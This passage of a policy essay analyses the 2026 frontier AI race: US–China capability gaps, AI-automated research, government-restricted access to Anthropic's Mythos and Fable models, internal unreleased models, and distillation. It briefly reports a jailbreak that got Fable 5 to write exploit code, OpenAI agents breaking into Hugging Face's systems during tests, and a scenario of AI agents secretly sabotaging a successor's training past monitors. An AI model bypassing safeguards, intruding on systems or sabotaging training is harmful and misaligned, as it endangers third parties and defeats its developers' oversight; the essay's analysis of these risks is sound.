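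Commentators read the July result in opposite ways. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) stressed that a model near the frontier that costs 40% less can upend the market without being the best. A week later, the British and American governments' testing institutes published a comparison much less favourable to Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of its tests was to build a working attack from a known software flaw. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The gap in hacking ability may matter more than the general gap for the danger of someone seizing power.

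The index may also overstate how capable Chinese models are. Epoch AI notes evidence that developers of open-weight models, which include most leading Chinese models, tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. CAISI, the American institute, judged in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older, and that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* counters that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that independent measures show a roughly constant gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro also scores just below GPT-5 on the ECI, so the dispute is more about the trend than about that model.

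The American record has risen by more than 11 points since July. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. On the ECI, a nine-month lag at that date would mean Chinese developers had barely improved on Kimi K3 since July. Most of these estimates fall between four and nine months.

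### How a lead could feed itself

So far, followers have caught up. Researchers at Forethought have argued that this could change once AI does most of the work of AI research, because the company with the best AI would then also have the best researchers. The argument needs four premises:

- AI does enough of the research to speed it up considerably.
- The leader has better AI for this than its rivals, or more chips to run it on.
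- Extra research effort produces improvements faster than they become harder to find.
- Rivals can't quickly copy the results.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the last two premises. Suppose the leader is at 174 and its rival at 169, and both normally gain 14 points a year. AI then speeds up research by half, so a developer that benefits gains 21 points a year. The table gives their positions after one year, depending on who benefits.

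| Who speeds up | Leader | Rival | Lead in points | Months the rival needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 188 | 183 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Only the leader | 195 | 183 | 12 | 10.3 |
| The leader now, the rival once it reaches 174 | 195 | 187.5 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Both at once | 195 | 190 | 5 | 2.9 |

If only the leader speeds up, its lead keeps growing. But a rival would presumably get the same help once its own AI became equally good. In that case the rival follows the same path 4.3 months later, and the lead grows in points but not in months. This remains true even if research keeps accelerating, as long as each company's speed depends only on how good its own AI is. The lead grows in months too only if the leader has another advantage, such as more compute or methods the rival can't discover. If the leader sells its best AI to everyone, including its rival's researchers,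 the last row is closer to the truth.

### How much research does AI do already?

Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, according to heeki's summary in *Moving faster than policy*. Stewart (2026) reports in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising steeply.

The share of code written by AI does not measure how much faster research goes, however, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes that part five times faster. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.68 of the original time, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the remaining 60% would limit the speed-up to about 1.7 times.

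The remaining part includes choosing what to investigate and judging what the results mean, and AI is still weak at both. None of the six models Hong tested reached the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Epoch AI's work differs from building models, so this is indirect evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, but it suggests people there still do a crucial part of the research.

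If AI were greatly accelerating research, the record ECI score should be rising faster than before. The trend up to August predicted a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% interval that reached 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the expected range. Bogaart and colleagues mention AI's contribution to research as a possible reason but call the score just one data point. The index accelerated once before, from 6 points a year to 14, but that followed the arrival of reasoning models and doesn't show that AI was doing the research. A gradual acceleration would also be hard to detect. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, tests for acceleration that starts on a single date and acknowledges that real acceleration might be more continuous.

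### What could hold the leader back

AI researchers need chips for their experiments. A laboratory could run a million copies of an excellent AI researcher but still have to wait for the results of a few large training runs. Economists disagree about how much this matters. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used AI companies' past spending to estimate how easily research labour could replace compute. Labour was a good substitute in one version of their model, but hardly a substitute at all in another that allowed for the rising cost of experiments near the frontier. Tom Davidson of Forethought has answered this kind of objection by arguing that better researchers would learn more from each experiment and run more of them at small scale. That is plausible for many ideas, but some methods work differently in large models than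 in small ones.

A compute shortage would hold back developers with few chips first. This is the most direct way concentrated compute could turn into a lasting capability lead.

Discoveries also become harder to make. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than offset the growing difficulty, so each doubling takes less time than the last even without new chips, while if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, but the estimates rely on past human research and have wide margins of error. r could also fall as researchers use up the easier improvements.

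Leaks also affect the lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate China's own compute, talent and data from what it gains from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, help from American models and distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If most Chinese progress came from American sources, China would slow down too. By the same reasoning, a leader that speeds up also gives its followers more to copy.

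Much of the knowledge that leaks between American companies probably leaves with staff who change jobs. A researcher who knows which approaches failed may save a new employer months of experiments. A company that relied mainly on AI systems to do its research would have fewer people who could leave with that knowledge, so this limit on the leader's advantage could weaken just as the other limits were being tested.

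### Why a four-month lead could become more dangerous

At the current rate of 14 points a year, a four-month lead is nearly five points. If progress were three times as fast, a four-month lead would be 14 points, which now takes a full year to gain. At ten times the current rate, it would be about 47 points, almost the difference between GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, and Fable 5.2.

Speeds like these are speculative, but some analysis supports them. In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that if AI became able to do all of AI research, there would be about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress then happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

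In such a scenario, the rival would still reach the leader's level four months later, and if progress then slowed, the lead in points would shrink again. But during those months the leader's AI could be so much better that nobody else could reliably detect what it was doing or defend against it, which is what worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Courts, legislatures and security teams would not have become ten times faster. A legislature that needs six months to pass an emergency law can respond in time to a slightly better model, but not to one that advances by several years' worth of progress during the debate.

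## Who is allowed to use the strongest models?

A developer's lead matters less to others if they can also use its best model. Access to the strongest American models changed several times within a few months in 2026. In April, about 50 organisations could use Anthropic's most capable model. The public got a restricted version on 9 June and lost it three days later, when the US government intervened.

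### Six measures of access

An observer can describe access to a model with six facts:

- how many organisations may use it
- which countries they are in
- what they pay
- which functions the developer has removed
- how long the developer used the model itself before anyone else could
- who decides

No single measure of access is enough. A developer might sell a model to everyone with its hacking abilities blocked and give the complete version to 100 companies. Many people could then use the model to write letters, but only those companies could use it to break into computers, so it makes sense to count users separately for each dangerous function. A published price can also be misleading, because a customer who can afford a model may still face a waiting list or a tight limit on use.

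### Anthropic chooses its partners

In early April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which were to use the model for cyber defence. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

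The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage, or up to $2 million each if 50 organisations shared it equally. For the first partners, getting onto the list was probably harder than paying.

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. By 2 June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to 12 months.

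The group was still small. Anthropic said in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Anthropic's 200 or so partners would be 0.1% of them.

OpenAI similarly offered a security model called GPT-5.5-cyber to a limited group through a programme called Daybreak. *Cut Off*, Leicht's essay about countries without frontier developers, describes security start-ups and allied governments looking through Anthropic's list of partners and finding only a few American corporations.

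Leicht expects access to narrow because developers and governments fear misuse and copying, Washington may use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, and chips are scarce. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but every additional user of a frontier model takes up compute that the developer could use for something else. A developer may therefore limit access for reasons that have little to do with safety or politics.

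### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

The US government had already begun to test models before their release. In May several developers signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing institute (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). President Trump went further on 2 June by signing the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

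The order creates a category called "covered frontier models", based on how good a model is at hacking. Officials measure this with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to a Politico report that SiliconANGLE (2026) cites.

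The 30 days come before the release to partners rather than the public, so the order sets no limit on how long everyone else might wait. It does call the arrangement voluntary and says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and block them. When a classifier blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

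According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. Anthropic told users when it had switched them to the older model, Opus 4.8, except when it suspected distillation. AI researchers objected to the secrecy, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too. Until then, an outsider testing Fable 5 could have unknowingly measured Opus 4.8 on some questions.

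On 12 June Anthropic received a US government letter that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

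The letter used export controls, the rules that limit which foreigners can receive sensitive American technology. These rules make it hard to count access by country because they also apply to foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French engineer in Texas. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned its clients that the ban might apply when a foreign employee used an internal company tool that passed requests to one of the models.

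The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, every one it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it.

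Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, around 100 according to reports in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The more dangerous version returned first, though for very few users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

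Public access was also slightly more limited after it was restored. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### How voluntary is the government's role?

On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. It had planned to release the model to everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI had agreed to approve access one customer at a time. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, so the request delayed public access by about 12 days.

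CNBC reported on 17 July that a new programme called Gold Eagle would let the government decide which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their general release. According to Quartz's summary (2026), the developers would need Washington's approval before bringing any partner into a launch. A White House official denied this and said "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

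The evidence for Gold Eagle's powers is fairly thin. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) gives much the same account as Quartz, but both rely on CNBC and its unnamed sources. Quartz also reported that Fable 5 was still unavailable, more than two weeks after Anthropic had restored it. The evidence would be much stronger if it included a named company that a developer wanted to give access to but the government turned down.

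The events of June are better documented, and "voluntary" is a generous description of them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 exactly two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor to withdraw two models in one evening. The White House may be right that no law required OpenAI to agree, but a company that is free to refuse still has to consider what the government could do next. Despite the June order's promise about licensing, the Commerce Department used other powers ten days later.

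In August the administration finished the framework the order had called for. Officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration didn't plan to publish it. Companies outside the meeting could not find out who counted as a trusted partner or whether a foreign government could be one.

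Some details of the framework have leaked. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and a risk to national security, and that a person familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that various officials would review each model, with no single office in charge. The developer would have to store the model in a high-security environment and log who used it.

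One leaked detail is that a developer would have to limit its own employees' use of a model during the review, which could last up to 30 days. This is unusual, since most rules about access apply only to outsiders. It would give the government a temporary say over internal use, but only for models that the developer chose to submit.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still secret on 10 September. By then a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups had asked the White House to publish it, according to Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Companies had good commercial reasons to want a place on the whitelist. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

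### What changed between April and December

The table applies some of the six measures to Anthropic's models, for which the record is most complete.

| Date in 2026 | Organisations with the least restricted version | Where they were | Best Anthropic model open to the public | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 | Launch partners all American | An older Claude model | Anthropic |
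| 2 June | About 200, once the new ones passed security checks | New partners in more than 15 countries | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, after talks with the government |
| 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | Not stated | Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | None | None | Opus 4.8 | Commerce Department |
| 26 June | Around 100 | United States | Opus 4.8 | Commerce Department |
| 1 July | The same group, with others under negotiation | United States | Fable 5 | Anthropic and the government |
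| November | Not stated | Not stated | Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, through applications |

By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The price had fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would have cost $50 in April and $16 in November. The newer model was also better, so access improved considerably for anyone Anthropic approved.

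The gap between the public and vetted users also narrowed. The public had waited about two months after Mythos Preview's announcement for a model of that class, but Fable 5.2, the public version, is the same underlying model as the vetted users' Mythos 5.2, with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, less than a percentage point below Mythos 5.2's 75.3%. The difference must be larger in hacking, which the safeguards are meant to limit. Anthropic reports only Mythos 5.2's score on its two cybersecurity tests, so outsiders can't tell how much weaker the public version is.

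It is also harder to tell how many organisations have the full version. Anthropic gave approximate numbers in April and June but gives none for Mythos 5.2. An application process can admit far more people than a list of invited partners or reject nearly everyone, and outsiders cannot tell which is happening without the number of applications and approvals. The government's part in approving partners also remained unclear, because its rules were still secret when CBS News checked in September.

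### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

There may be a bigger difference, known as the internal-external gap, between the best public models and those that the developers' own staff use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed anyone could release the models safely, and some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

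"Far more powerful" is a vague description, and employees who are alarmed by a model may not be the best judges of its average ability. There is some public evidence from mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. These are extraordinary achievements, but they don't show how much better the models are at hacking or political strategy, or how a public model would have done with the same amount of compute.

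Analysts could measure the gap in time or in capability. Measuring it in time requires knowing when staff first used a model and when outsiders could. Developers rarely publish the first date, and it tends to come out after something goes wrong. For example, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to tests of an unreleased model in early May, according to Nolan. We therefore know that one model was running inside the company by early May, but without its name we can't tell how long the public waited for it.

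To measure the capability gap between its internal and public models, a developer would have to run both on the same benchmarks. At the recent rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 90-day delay before public release corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 points, and the gap would be larger if progress sped up.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects the delay before release to lengthen. To release a model, a developer has to build safeguards, design products, satisfy its lawyers and train the model in skills that its own researchers don't need, such as making slides. This work takes staff away from building the next model. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens another group of workers. Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that a company close to superintelligence would see little reason to release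 its models, since reaching superintelligence first would be worth much more than a few months of sales.

So far, commercial incentives have favored releasing the strongest models without a long delay. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers and have enormous compute bills, so a long delay would cost them revenue they need. Patel's prediction depends on investors being willing to pay for research that brings in little money for a while.

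### Should the public get a model before it builds its successor?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal waiting period during which a developer could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. The period would initially last 60 to 90 days after training. In response, Patel's essay proposes that the model also be available to the public during that time, for at least 90 days before the developer could use it to build a successor.

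The rule would limit a developer to about four generations of self-improving AI a year, however quickly each one could design the next. Patel hopes it would also expose faults while they could still be fixed, alert the public and governments, slow the race between companies, and stop the leader from keeping an enormous advantage to itself.

A developer would not have to release every model, or release one before its safeguards were ready. The public version could be more restricted than the internal one. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable had been available to the public. The public version might also refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to overtake American companies during the waiting period.

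Some of the employees who spoke to Mills oppose any release of the best models because they think the models are too dangerous. Patel replies that a developer that can't trust its safeguards when the public uses a model should trust them even less when the model is building a more powerful AI. Monitors that miss a user's attempt to make a biological weapon, for instance, would probably also miss a group of AI agents secretly sabotaging the next model's training. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded part of this point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

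This reply is convincing about AI that acts against its developer's wishes, but less so about human misuse. A public model has to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom will try thousands of jailbreaks. A few hundred vetted researchers are a much smaller threat, so a model could be safe enough for them and still be too dangerous for everyone else. Biological weapons are a hard case for Patel's rule because one successful user could do irreversible harm.

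The rule also has some gaps as a protection against concentrated power. It restricts only the use of a model to build its successor, so a developer could keep a model secret and use it for hacking, lobbying or planning a coup without breaking the rule. And if the public version still refused to do AI research after the 90 days, only the developer could use the model for the work that matters most to its lead.

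Enforcement would be difficult too. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and an inspector would have to decide whether an internal model that fixed a bug in the company's training software had helped to build its successor. A developer could also technically comply while charging the public a thousand times the usual price. A workable law would need to cap the price and set minimums for the number of users and the functions available.

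### Protection against misuse or control by a few

The same restriction on access can both keep dangerous tools away from criminals and give a few companies and officials the exclusive advantage that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Anthropic, for example, may sincerely want to protect hospitals and power stations, while its partners gain an advantage over competitors who have to wait for access.

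Much of what happened in 2026 fits the first explanation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could repair widely used software, and they found thousands of flaws. Anthropic then admitted more partners, cut the price and released a public version, Fable 5, with mainly the dangerous functions blocked. A company that only wanted to keep a powerful tool for its friends would have had little reason to release Fable 5.

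The export controls fit this explanation less well. They cut off a Canadian hospital's programmers, but if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. This may be partly because export controls are designed to restrict foreigners. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it points out that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since earlier in the year, so officials may have had a motive to punish the company.

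By Nolan's account, the secret framework appears to leave out open-weight models, even though the Chinese ones are among those that worry Washington most. This could be a practical choice, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Some smaller developers fear that customers will choose closed models because they seem to have the government's approval.

The Stimson Center concludes that restrictions can provide only a short delay, since other developers will soon have similar models, and that governments should put more effort into repairing vulnerable systems. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and mainly objects to making such restrictions a habit. There are four practical ways to tell whether that is happening.

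Published criteria are the easiest to check, because an organisation that a developer or official has turned down can compare itself with the criteria and with the organisations that were accepted. Anthropic has explained in general terms how it chose its Glasswing partners, but the government has not published how it defines a trusted partner. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which an administration lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. With the present secrecy, the public might never find out. Some details of the hacking tests may need to stay secret so that attackers can't learn from them, but that doesn't justify hiding the conditions for becoming a partner.

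A right of appeal would force the people who restrict access to give reasons to someone independent. On 12 June Anthropic had only a letter without details and had to negotiate to get the restrictions lifted. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. An appeal would have to move unusually quickly for a court, because 18 days is a long time for a company to be without its best product.

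Expiry dates matter because the case for restricting an ability weakens once other models have it. Anthropic's forecast on 2 June implied that many competitors would have models like Mythos Preview between December 2026 and June 2027. If officials still restricted access to that level of ability long afterwards, preventing misuse would be a less plausible reason, unless defenders still needed time to repair their software. But expiry dates for individual models don't guarantee that the public catches up. If a new model appeared every three months and each stayed restricted for six, the public would always be two generations behind, even though every restriction ended on time.

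Independent access means that people who might have to resist the developer or the government can also use the strongest models. British government testers and private organisations tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release, which was useful for safety. However, the Glasswing launch partners were mostly large technology companies, and several, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also supply Anthropic with compute. A court, an opposition party or a newspaper that wanted to investigate an abuse of power would not have met Anthropic's criteria, because none of them maintains software that 100 million people depend on.

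## Do copying and open models undo concentration?

A newspaper or court that can't get into a developer's partner programme can still download an open-weight model. Estimates from 2026 put the best of these models about three to ten months behind the best closed ones. If open models always catch up that quickly, nobody can keep a new ability to themselves for long. But users still need chips to run the model, and its developer can decide not to publish the next one.

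### How methods and people spread

A rival can learn from published papers, from researchers who change jobs, or from seeing that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with perhaps a tenth of o1's compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

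This kind of copying narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, and Epoch AI doubts that it does. OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's papers too. Researchers move in both directions, and higher pay gives the leaders an advantage in hiring. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. A follower that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for its own training run.

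### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a follower copy what a model can do without learning how its developer built it. The follower sends a large set of questions and tasks to the stronger model (the "teacher"), throws away the poor answers, and trains its own model (the "student") to produce the good ones. The follower doesn't need the teacher's weights, but it does need a way to query the teacher.

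AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example of copying. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it in any number of training runs.

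Commercial distillation can be much larger. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so volume alone wouldn't necessarily reveal that an account was fraudulent.

The evidence on how much compute this saves is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the saving was several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but at least a hundredfold on MATH, a mathematics test. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH, not far below R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on GPQA, where R1 scored 71.5% and guessing would give 25%. Copying into a small model seems to preserve narrow skills much better than broad knowledge.

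Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed to develop a wide range of skills several-fold, but not tenfold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), combined. If that guess is right, distillation would narrow the gap but not close it. Reasoning models also need a lot of trial-and-error training, which the developer doing the copying has to run on its own chips.

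### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of relying on distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claim the companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bypassed geographic restrictions through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement".

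The advisory has detailed lists of the models that each company allegedly copied, but some of the dates don't fit. The agencies say DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on data it took between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the agencies' list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

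The advisory also accuses Moonshot of using significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been open to the public for only about 18 days (three in June, before Anthropic withdrew it, and 15 in July). That might be long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but not to build one. The older American models that Moonshot allegedly queried from mid-2025 could have contributed much more.

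The Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Chinese officials took a milder line in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

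The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering, algorithms and data. Both accounts are self-interested, since Washington wants to justify tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

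Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he expected the copies' abilities to fade as American companies got better at blocking distillation. The researchers in Shanghai worried that developers who rely too heavily on distillation will depend on other people's breakthroughs.

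Competitors can't distil a model from its outputs if nobody outside the company can query it. Claude Mythos Preview was nearly that restricted in April, when only about 50 organisations could use it. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview's, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. Z.ai may have learned from other American models, since the agencies accuse it of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, or someone with access to Mythos Preview may have leaked its outputs. Restricting Mythos Preview seems to have kept this ability exclusive for only about five months, which is the best evidence so far that a leader can't preserve its advantage just by limiting access.

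### How many months behind are open models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day since January and looked for the most recent date when the record-holder on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was not clearly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It treated the open model as level with the record-holder if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

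Open models lagged by an average of four months under a lenient test. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

Other researchers used different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew on 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The latest estimates in *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's research on the subject, cover hacking and a visual test based on assembling IKEA furniture.

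| Source | Date or period | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI, open model roughly level | 4 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI, open model ahead | 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Early 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Early 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
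| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The longer lags are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work, because a developer can tune a model for public tests but not for private ones. The 3.4-month estimate also doesn't reflect that Fable 5 had already reached 60 when GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51.

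All these estimates compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that matches it four months after release comes seven months after the developer's staff began using it.

None of this suggests that the lag is shrinking. The LessWrong post finds that it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. But open models have become much more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

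### Who uses Chinese models?

Chinese models handled about two thirds of the tokens on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to the Chinese news report *中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球，占据全球三分之二市场份额* (Jiemian, 2026). This figure covers all Chinese models, not just open-weight ones. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Alibaba offers some of its models only as an online service.

Many American companies had also switched to Chinese models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that these models accounted for about 60% of American companies' OpenRouter tokens in July, and that one estimate puts the share a year earlier at under 10%.

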